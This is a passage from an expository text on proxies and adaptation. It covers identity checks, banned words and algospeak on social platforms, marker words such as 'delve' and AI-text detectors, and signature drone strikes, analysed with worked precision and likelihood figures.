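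Checking only flagged accounts spares most customers, but most of the people checked are still innocent. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to barred users, and its warning signs appear on 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It would ask 4,000 barred users and 19,900 permitted ones for documents. If one in ten permitted users could not or would not comply, 1,990 would lose access. Checking everybody would also cover the 1,000 barred users the signs missed, but at the same rate of non-compliance it would shut out 99,500 permitted users.

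Those who drop out are probably not a random tenth of users. People without a passport or driving licence may be unable to comply, and people who fear being identified for good reason, such as dissidents or victims of abuse, may refuse. Dropping out is therefore poor evidence that an account is fake or barred, and a service that counts everyone who drops out as a caught offender will overstate its precision. For those who comply, the check links their legal name to everything they write on the service, which for a chatbot can include medical and legal questions. The service or a contractor may also have to store the documents, and a leak would do more lasting harm than a lost password because people cannot easily change their name or face.

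A verified identity is still a proxy. It shows who passed the check, but not who uses the account afterwards or on whose behalf. That may be enough for a social network that limits each person to one account. A regional ban that covers companies' foreign subsidiaries is harder to enforce with identity checks, because an employee in Singapore can prove who they are and where they live without revealing who owns their employer.

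## Banned words and hashtags

An online service that cannot tell who is behind an account can still check what the account posts. The simplest way is to have software compare each post with a list of words. If it finds a match, it deletes the post, hides it from search results, adds a warning or sends it to a human reviewer. The target category is a kind of speech, such as encouragement of self-harm or praise for terrorists, and the proxy is a word that often occurs in it.

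Keyword rules are fast, and a reviewer can easily see why one flagged a post. But a word is about the easiest sign to change of any discussed so far, because writer and reader only have to agree on a substitute. Spammers who buy followers have to pay for every account, whereas once a few people have made the effort to establish a substitute word, everyone else can simply copy it. The main drawback for writers is then losing readers, since some people will not understand the new word and others will search for the old one.

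Many people call such substitutes "algospeak". Two well-known English examples are "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "seggs" for "sex".

### Who switches

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a service promote self-harm. A listed word appears in 700 of them and in 2,100 other posts, including news reports, health advice and accounts by people who have harmed themselves. A rule that flags the word has a recall of 70% and a precision of 25%. Then some users switch to a substitute. The table shows how well each word identifies posts that promote self-harm, depending on who switches.

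| Who switches to the substitute | Precision of the old word | Precision of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of promoters, nobody else | 6% | 100% |
| 80% of promoters, 20% of others | 8% | 57% |
| 80% of promoters, 80% of others | 25% | 25% |
| 20% of promoters, 80% of others | 57% | 8% |

If mostly promoters switch, the old word becomes nearly useless and the substitute is a better sign than the old word was. If mostly other people switch, the old word becomes a better sign, and a moderator who adds the substitute to the list will mainly remove posts the rule wasn't meant to catch. Listing both words returns recall to 70% and precision to 25% in all four cases, so updating the list can at best restore the original accuracy until the next substitute appears.

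### Hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram restricted some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users could still post the banned tags, but searches for them returned no results. Other tags stayed searchable with a warning and links to sources of help.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied what happened next, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They started with 17 restricted tags and grouped altered spellings under the original tag. (The paper's title is an altered spelling of "thigh gap".) Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports an average of 40 variants per tag, or nearly 700 in all. One tag had 107. Users largely stopped using the banned tags themselves, so a count of those tags would have suggested that the policy had worked.

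Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

Georgia Tech's headline says that banning words "makes it worse", which goes further than these comparisons support. The people who learned new tags were probably the most committed members, and they may have posted darker material and responded to each other more before the ban too. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, offers another explanation. She says a search now brought up dozens of similar tags and therefore more posts to respond to. Comparing tags cannot separate these two explanations. It also does not show how many people the posts reached, and the ban may have kept some newcomers from finding the community.

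If committed members did switch first, Instagram was near the top of the table, and the altered tags were a better sign of dangerous content than the originals, though any such advantage did not last. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard (2018) reports that users had begun to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A word list cannot catch a post without words, so a service has to examine the picture or the account's connections.

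People in recovery seem to disguise their words as well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted altered hashtags on TikTok, including four misspellings of phrases about recovery or awareness. Those four appeared 387 times, and 224 of those uses came with the tag #recovery. A tag does not prove what a video contains, and four tags are a small sample. But a moderator who assumed that anyone misspelling such a phrase had something to hide would probably often be wrong.

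Later research is also more favourable to moderation than the Instagram study. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders in 2.6 million tweets, about 15,000 TikTok videos and nearly 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. Content that glorified anorexia flourished on Twitter, where a search for a term used by the pro-anorexia community still worked in March 2023. TikTok redirected such searches to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned whole forums in 2018. Discussions on those two services focused more on recovery.

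Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference to moderation. If so, which is plausible, restrictions can shrink a harmful community even if its remaining members evade them. But the three services differ in many other ways, and banning forums, as Reddit did, is different from banning words. The researchers also found their TikTok videos by searching for keywords. The sample could be missing harmful videos whose posters had switched to other words, which would make TikTok look healthier than it was.

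### Guessing at TikTok's rules

Instagram users could find out which tags it had banned by searching for them, but TikTok creators mostly have to guess. In interviews in June and July 2022, 19 creators from the United States, Britain and Canada described how they worked out what TikTok restricted. Each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and their subjects included sex education, lesbian and gay life, autism and racism. Some tested which videos TikTok would leave alone, some studied its published guidelines, and others copied fellow creators. Most had concluded that TikTok scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for unwanted words. Several thought it also analysed the sound, so they spoke in code or whispered.

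Many of them had started after losing videos they considered harmless. One, who taught viewers about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because its text included the word "harassment". Videos with the word partly disguised stayed up. Another used a substitute for "white" when discussing race, and felt obliged to use it even when talking about a favourite colour.

These creators are the "others" in the table. They had a strong reason to switch, since they posted often and depended on reaching an audience. They also noticed that TikTok caught up with popular substitutes, so they invented new ones. There is a little independent evidence that TikTok catches up. Before the interviews, the researchers searched TikTok for 70 known code words, and three of the searches brought up a reminder of the guidelines or a crisis helpline instead of videos. A substitute that mostly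 teachers and victims use belongs in the bottom row of the table if TikTok penalises it.

The interviews cannot show how common that is, because the researchers looked for people who used code words, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part. The creators also didn't know why TikTok had removed any particular video. Many suspected that hostile viewers had reported them. If so, changing a word would have made no difference.

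### Chinese film captions

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured the practice on a much larger scale, in 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually to a much larger audience, so Zhao assumes the creators had Chinese platforms in mind rather than YouTube. The narrators generally say the ordinary word aloud while the caption shows an altered one, which makes the alterations easier to recognise.

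Software first extracted the captions from the picture. Zhao then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and to infer the originals. In one caption, for example, an L had replaced the second character of the word for "elf". Zhao checked the model's answers by hand and kept 2,067 altered words, then counted how often each word appeared in altered and ordinary form. The count leaves out emojis, euphemisms and skipped words, so it understates how much creators changed.

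About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word. The table gives the rates for some of the topics and the total for all 15.

| Topic | Altered uses | Ordinary uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
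| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.2% |
| All topics | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

Most channels altered some words, but not often. The count included only words that some creator had disguised, and 97% of their uses were in the ordinary form. A keyword rule would still have caught nearly all of those uses. A minority of channels did much of the altering, with about 30% altering more than a tenth of these words.

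The creators were summarising films, so few of their references to murder and poisoning can have been the kind of speech that moderation rules are meant to stop. Disguising these words would therefore do little to weaken a rule against real threats, but would do more to weaken a rule that treated disguised words as suspicious.

### Rules that may not exist

Some of the alterations are hard to explain by any known rule. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and platforms enforce it against sellers. But creators also disguised "first" in film summaries, where they were not selling anything. A Douyin vice-president has said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce, and that many supposedly forbidden words are rumours spread by unofficial guides. One example is "money", which users commonly replace with a character meaning "rice".

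Creators can also buy software that warns them about risky words. Zhao restored the original wording in a random 5% of the text and ran it through two of these tools. At least one tool flagged 61 of 171 words that creators had altered (36%). The tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had left alone. Creators were evidently not just following the software. The two tools often gave different reasons for flagging the same word.

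Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms moderate. The study shows that creators act on beliefs that go well beyond the published rules, but it cannot show that those beliefs are false, because outsiders do not know what Douyin's system restricts. Zhao could not establish which Chinese platform, if any, penalised these words.

Creators seem to have followed rules more closely when they knew of them. Zhao compared 498 videos containing a sponsor's advertisement with other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. Creators altered absolute words such as "first" more often in the videos with advertisements (3.0% against 2.2%) and words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%). Overall, the alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with advertisements, although Zhao had expected people with money at stake to be more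 cautious. The reason for this difference is unclear, because these videos were only 0.3% of the total and Zhao found no change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement in a separate test.

In the Nairobi experiment, keeping the rule secret largely prevented adaptation because people could not guess which phone habits counted. But anyone can guess that a moderator might dislike the word "kill", so keeping a rule about words secret may lead people to change many more words than the rule requires.

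Some people may also respond by avoiding a subject completely. Zhao's list contained hardly any of the most politically sensitive terms, perhaps because creators did this. A count of altered words in captions cannot measure such avoidance, because it covers only videos that were made.

### Arabic posts on Facebook

Facebook's moderation of Arabic became controversial in May 2021, when many Arab users said the company was deleting posts in support of Palestinians during the fighting between Israel and Hamas and the protests over evictions in East Jerusalem. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who should set the Standards?*, asked users to send in posts that Facebook had removed, and obtained 448 with enough detail to assess. About 82% of these concerned the conflict.

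The researchers then recruited 106 Arabic-speaking annotators from six countries. Ten of them judged each post against a translation of Facebook's standards, without knowing that it came from Facebook or had been deleted. To stay in the study, annotators had to get at least 80% of a set of clear-cut test posts right. They found no violation in 59% of the judgements. At least seven of the ten annotators agreed that there was no violation in 53% of the posts and that there was one in 33%.

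The 59% comes from posts by people who answered an appeal on one researcher's Facebook page, so it is not an error rate for Facebook's moderation. People whose posts clearly broke the rules had less reason to take part, and 93% of the responses described the company as highly biased. The study also does not isolate the effect of keywords, because it is unknown whether software, a reviewer or another user's complaint led to each deletion.

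The disagreement was partly about the target category itself. Most annotators agreed that posts insulting Jews, Indians or atheists broke the rules, but most did not agree that posts supporting Palestinian armed groups or their leaders did. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten annotators saw a violation. Facebook bans praise for organisations and people it has designated as dangerous. It may well have counted the prayer as praise, and a better detector would not settle whether it was.

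Other deletions look more like ordinary mistakes. One post said that an ignorant Muslim woman means an ignorant nation and urged people to seek knowledge. Nine of the ten annotators found nothing wrong with it, and Magdy and colleagues suggest that an algorithm misclassified its support for women's education as an attack on women. Users had appealed in about two-thirds of the cases, but only 16 appeals succeeded.

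Some users responded by changing how they wrote. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, collected Facebook posts and mapped the most common substitutes across the Arab world. Their summary, *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?*, mentions users who split words or left out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters. Early Arabic writing also lacked the dots, and readers can often supply them from context.

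Hosny and Nasef call this resistance to censorship, but a moderator might call it evasion. A supporter of a banned group and a person mourning a relative can use the same spelling, so the spelling alone does not show which of them wrote the post.

### One word and its context

English speakers usually translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr". Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed posts that applied the word to someone it had designated as dangerous, because it treated this as praise, but did not ban the word outright. Communities use the word in many ways, and Meta acknowledged that it might be removing posts that were not meant to support terrorism.

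In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, found the policy disproportionate. Meta had told the board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to a designated event such as an attack. Even then, it said, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

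Meta accepted this in July 2024, after testing the narrower rule on a sample of real posts. It reported that the rule still caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. Requiring a second sign should raise precision, because a post by a mourner or a journalist is less likely to contain both. It will usually lower recall, and someone who wants to praise an attacker can leave out the picture of the weapon. Meta published no figures from its test and does not plan to release accuracy figures by language, so outsiders cannot tell how large either effect was.

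### Language models as moderators

Recognising a disguised word and judging the post that contains it are separate tasks. People often conflate them when they reply to these problems that disguising a word no longer helps because language models can interpret what a post means.

Models are good at recognising words. After Zhao fine-tuned GPT-4o on just 20 examples, it found most of the entries for a dictionary of more than 2,000 altered words. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones should do better. But the conditions were favourable, because Zhao told the model what kind of substitution to look for and removed its mistakes by hand. Zhao could not estimate how many altered words the model missed. Some altered words were ambiguous even to human readers. One could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person", and readers could tell which only from the rest of the caption or the video.

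A model that recognises substitutes for banned words only restores the filter's original precision. In the hypothetical service above, a model that translated every substitute back into the listed word would flag the same 700 promoters and 2,100 other people as on the first day, a precision of 25%. To do better, the model has to distinguish someone who describes harassment from someone who commits it.

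A model that uses the whole post has a much better chance of this than a list, and it might well have spared the video about sexual assault. Measuring the improvement is harder, because people applying the same rules to the same post often disagree. Magdy and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were close to evenly split on about 15% of the posts. A model that followed their majority view would have reversed Facebook's decisions on more than half the posts, and one trained on Facebook's decisions would have repeated the deletions they objected to.

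People can adapt to a language model too, though it should be harder. If thousands of strangers can learn a code from public posts, a model can learn it from the same posts. But a small group can agree on its code in private, or share pictures without any text, as the users Gerrard describes had started to do. Models will therefore probably be better at stopping a campaign aimed at the general public than at finding a closed community.

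People may not go back to ordinary words even if models improve. Douyin officials say its system can already recognise altered words, which would make altering them pointless, but creators still do it. Creators cannot see how the system rates a video, so if one attracts few viewers, they may blame a word in the caption, and changing that word next time takes almost no effort.

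## Words that mark AI-written text

Teachers, editors and readers use certain words as a proxy for whether a language model wrote or revised a text. The best-known of these words is "delve".

Chatbots overuse certain words, probably because of how companies train them. After a model learns from a large body of text, people rate its answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research that traces the overuse to this later stage rather than to the original text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2024 researchers had noticed these words spreading through scientific papers.

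### Counting excess words

Epidemiologists measure the toll of a pandemic by comparing deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they compared the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it with

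expected share = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, the researchers used its 2022 share as the baseline, which keeps the estimated excess low. The method needs no samples of AI writing, so they did not have to guess which models scientists use or what scientists ask for.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The gap in percentage points is more informative for common words such as "potential", which was 5.2 points above its expected share of abstracts. There were 379 style words with a marked excess, and two-thirds of them were verbs. The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary, but almost entirely through words for new subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

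If chatbots caused the excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have been written or edited with one. To raise this minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words raised the minimum to 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", raised it to 13.4%. They settled on 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The minimum was about 5% for papers from Britain and 20% for those from China, but this difference may arise because native speakers are better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

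The true share can be much higher than the minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, suppose that a share *β* of papers had help from a model, and that a word appears in a share *h* of the other papers and *m* of the assisted ones. The observed share is then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

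The share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, *m*, is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If the word appears in a share *q* of all abstracts and would appear in a share *h* without AI, then the share written with AI help, *β*, is at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were written with AI help. With a large enough group of words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them, so *m* approaches 1 and the minimum approaches the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that share at 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, where a model may have helped with only one passage, the December figure was 89%.

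### After the words became famous

In March and April 2024, two widely read papers listed words typical of ChatGPT, such as "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". Posts about "delve" appeared online between 30 March and 1 April, according to the references in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word use in the abstracts of 1.3 million papers on arXiv, where scientists post work before publication. Use of these words fell from April, while use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. A third paper had listed those two, but it had 11 citations when Geng and Trotta checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the others.

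*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the full texts of papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction.

| Uses per 10,000 words | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

In 2024, about 89% of the uses of "delve" were in excess of the 2022 level, so the word was a strong sign of AI help. By 2026 the excess was gone, and a reader who still relied on "delve" would mostly suspect people who would have written it anyway. But the excess share for "underscore" rose from 86% to 90%.

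"Delve" always had very low recall because it is rare. According to figures in Cokyasar's *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), it occurred 8.1 times per million words in engineering abstracts from 2023 to 2025, or roughly once in 650 abstracts.

Other markers have also started to become less common. Cokyasar tracked 31 of them in 1.8 million engineering articles. Their combined frequency in abstracts peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December, still nearly twice the level expected from the earlier trend. In a study of full texts across many fields, *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), 30 of 80 markers became less common in 2025.

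### Authors, prompts or newer models

Authors may have deleted the famous words from a chatbot's draft, told the chatbot not to use them, or moved to a newer model that uses them less. Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to authors avoiding the words because it began in April 2024, before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May. They also showed that a sentence in the prompt banning four of the words made GPT-4o mini use them less, though it did not drop them completely. A published abstract looks the same whether its author deleted "delve" or banned it in the prompt, so word counts cannot distinguish the two.

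Kosch and colleagues attribute the decline of some marker words to changes in the models. They argue that authors who wanted to hide AI help would have dropped all the known markers. This argument is fairly weak, because "delve" was much more famous than the rest. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) provide better evidence in *Beyond Via*. They had older and newer models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that the newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". They also found that "together" became much rarer in real abstracts and then rapidly more common, which matches a difference between older and newer models. Few authors would have avoided "together" to hide AI help, so their caution is an unlikely explanation.

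Korean abstracts show the same pattern. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the words that declined in 2026 were the ones a 2024 model produced most often, while those still rising were typical of 2026 models. According to the study, some decline was to be expected anyway, because the declining words had been chosen for their extreme frequency in 2024.

Most plausibly, authors started the decline in spring 2024 and newer models caused much of the later drop. Proving this would require authors' drafts or their conversations with chatbots. OpenAI may have adapted on its customers' behalf by training its models to avoid "delve" because the word had become an embarrassment, or the change may have been drift, a side effect of new training. Either way, using the current model was enough to remove this sign of AI use from an author's text, even if the author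 had never heard of the problem.

### Borrowed vocabulary

The sign also weakens if people start using chatbot words in their own writing, which is the second route to collapse. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this in speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's answer. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation. For each chatbot word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT.

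In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below that level, and to 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. This suggests that some speakers avoided the word on purpose. If a newer model rarely used "delve", the word's use in speech might return to its old level, but it probably wouldn't fall further, since Yakura and colleagues found no decline in speech for the words ChatGPT underuses. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their comparison levels.

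In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment had only one session, so it does not show how long the habit lasts.

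The participants had nothing to gain from using the new words, so this is drift rather than adaptation, but it likewise makes the words a less reliable sign of AI-written text. For rare words the effect looks small so far. If scientists had increased their own use of "delves" by 44%, as the podcasters did, the 28-fold excess in biomedical abstracts would shrink to about 19-fold.

Estimates based on large groups of common words are more fragile. In one version of their analysis, Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of 251 markers in 95% of full papers from 2025. Their estimate that 68% of the papers had AI help implies that about 84% would have contained a marker without chatbots. If changes in human vocabulary alone had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would be only 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues think that human vocabulary changes too slowly for this to matter much, and that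 people who avoid marker words lower the estimate. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

### Estimates and accusations

A word can support a good estimate of AI use across thousands of texts and still be useless as evidence against one author. If 68% of abstracts in December 2025 had AI help, the figures for the word "these" imply that it appeared in 58% of the assisted abstracts and 33% of the others. The table applies these percentages to 10,000 abstracts.

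| | Contains "these" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped | 3,944 | 2,856 | 6,800 |
| No AI | 1,056 | 2,144 | 3,200 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A researcher who expects 3,300 abstracts to contain "these" and counts 5,000 can be confident that something has changed, since chance would typically move the count by only about 50. But an editor who accused all 5,000 authors of using AI would be wrong about 1,056 of them. The editor would be right 79% of the time, not much better than the 68% from accusing everybody. The likelihood ratio is only 1.8, meaning that "these" is 1.8 times as likely to appear in an abstract written with AI as in one written without it.

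Longer lists of markers do not solve the problem. Cokyasar found at least one of 31 markers in 33% of engineering abstracts published before ChatGPT was available, and none in 46% of those published later.

Population estimates also stay more reliable when authors try to hide AI help, because researchers can switch to words that have not attracted attention. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) used only marker words that kept becoming more common after the publicity of early 2024. It adds that authors can easily remove words that chatbots overuse, but will find it harder to put back words that chatbots leave out. Geng, Dong and Poibeau found, for example, that "the" and "of" have become rarer in arXiv abstracts. Authors have little reason to correct this, because using "the" less often does not lead to accusations of AI use.

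An average can still hide large differences between sites. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow, which banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot's release. Across the network, use of 56 marker words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. On the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers, the rise was about 29% compared with ordinary words, and on the most edited third there was none. Liu could not tell whether users of the heavily edited sites relied less on chatbots or were better at removing the signs.

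### Detectors and honest writers

When schools and journals want to judge a single text, they often use AI detectors, programs that weigh many features of the writing at once. A 2023 study ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people learning English, and on average they wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that this result may not apply to current detectors.

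In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts a detector flagged, ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. The editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely. A 0% rate alone doesn't show that a detector works, since one that flagged nothing would also achieve it.

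*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, very rarely applied the label "AI" to university admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. However, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A university that wants to catch applicants who only had a chatbot polish their essays would need to count the "mixed" label, and would therefore falsely accuse more applicants.

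Essays written before ChatGPT's release are reliable examples of human writing because their authors could not have used it. But because they predate it, they cannot be used to measure how often a detector flags students who write their own essays but have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary.

When a university checks every essay, even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations. A hypothetical rate of 0.5% would produce 100 from 20,000 honest essays. Those students would have little evidence to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, whereas an AI detector provides only a label and a score. Detectors may also make more mistakes with some groups of writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only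 for texts under 300 words. For autistic writers, the evidence so far is anecdotal.

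## Carried weapons, convoys and speedboats: signature strikes

Armed forces also use proxies, and a mistake can kill someone. In a signature strike, attackers fire on people they haven't identified because those people's behaviour fits a pattern, or signature, that the attackers associate with the enemy. In a personality strike, they have identified a particular person. The target category in signature strikes is usually enemy combatants, and reported signatures include carrying weapons, travelling in convoy and training in groups.

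The evidence on these proxies is much weaker than for poverty scores or card payments. Governments keep the criteria secret, most public accounts come from anonymous officials, and a strike often kills the people who could have shown that it was a mistake.

### The rules in Pakistan

American forces used similar signs long before they had armed drones. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes the memoir of Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam as an army officer. If a helicopter crew spotted a peasant who looked suspicious and might be a "military-age male", the pilot would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. But farmers might also run from gunfire, so movement was a poor sign that someone was a fighter.

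In November 2002 the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, with a drone strike on his car in Yemen. An analyst had recognised his voice on a satellite phone, but the agency did not know who the five other men in the car were. Zenko counts this as the first signature strike, though the voice identification makes it partly a personality strike. The women in the group had taken a second car, and an official said the Americans would not have fired if the women had been in the first. A member of the Senate intelligence committee later wondered what would happen if the women got into the same car next time. A group that learned of this rule could easily have had women ride with the men.

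The practice in Pakistan dates from early 2008, when President George W. Bush's advisers relaxed the rules for attacks near the Afghan border. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Tech's *World and Nation* (2008), American operators had previously needed to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader, but could now strike a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. The change might matter most at a secret CIA base in Pakistan, according to the version in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Bush lowered the threshold again that summer. An official described the new rule as "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", under which the CIA could hit a target if doing so seemed reasonable.

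The journalist Peter Bergen counted three drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007 and 34 in 2008. The new rules presumably contributed to the increase, but the United States also expanded its surveillance of the area in 2008, which may explain part of it.

ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* lists the signatures that officials had described to reporters or in a leaked cable. The table gives some of the signatures for Pakistan.

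| Reported signature | Who described it, and when |
|---|---|
| Convoys like those of leaders on the run | American and Pakistani officials, February 2008 |
| Terrorist training camps | US diplomatic cable, October 2009 |
| Unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound | Officials, May 2010 |
| Travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound | US officials, February 2011 |
| Large groups of armed men | Senior intelligence official, March 2012 |
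| Being a man aged between 20 and 40 | Cameron Munter, former ambassador to Pakistan, November 2012 |
| Armed men in pickup trucks heading for the Afghan border | Dennis Blair, former director of national intelligence, January 2013 |

Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others, because hardly any civilians assemble car bombs but many are men between 20 and 40. Munter's definition sounds more like a complaint than a written rule. Another official recalled a joke that the CIA would see three men doing jumping jacks and think it had found a training camp.

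Officials said the decisions rested on much more than a single sign. They described days of drone surveillance combined with other intelligence, and argued that apparently low-ranking people could be essential to an armed group. One said in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made it obvious they were a threat.

President Barack Obama was uneasy when he first learned of signature strikes. According to an account that Zenko cites, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me". He still let the strikes continue, and in April 2012 he approved them in Yemen, reportedly under stricter criteria that required signs of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans. In public, his officials spoke only about strikes on specific individuals.

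### Guns where many civilians carry them

In rural Afghanistan and along the Pakistani border, many civilians keep rifles to protect their families and property. Suppose a district has 10,000 men, 200 of them are fighters, and 60% of the fighters carry a rifle openly on a given day. The table shows how the usefulness of an openly carried rifle as a sign of a fighter depends on how many of the other 9,800 men carry one too.

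| Civilian men who carry a rifle | Armed fighters | Armed civilians | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 120 | 71% |
| 5% | 120 | 490 | 12 | 20% |
| 20% | 120 | 1,960 | 3 | 6% |

Carrying a weapon is a weak sign that a man is a fighter, even before anyone adapts to its use as a sign. If one civilian in five is armed, only about 6% of armed men are fighters. That share would rise to only 9% if every fighter carried a rifle all the time.

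Observers can look for several signs at once, such as a group of armed men travelling at night. Suppose each of these three signs is three times as common among fighters as among civilians. If the signs are unrelated within each group, the ratios multiply to 27, and precision rises from 6% with one sign to 36% with all three. But civilians who have to cross dangerous country may carry rifles, travel together and go by night because they are afraid. If nearly every civilian who shows one sign also shows the others, precision stays close to 6%, and an observer who multiplies the ratios will greatly overestimate it.

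### Dropped rifles in Marjah

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, tightened the rules on the use of force after public anger about civilian deaths. The following February, about 15,000 troops took part in an offensive against Marjah, a Taliban stronghold in the south. Three days into the offensive, some of them described the effect of the rules in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

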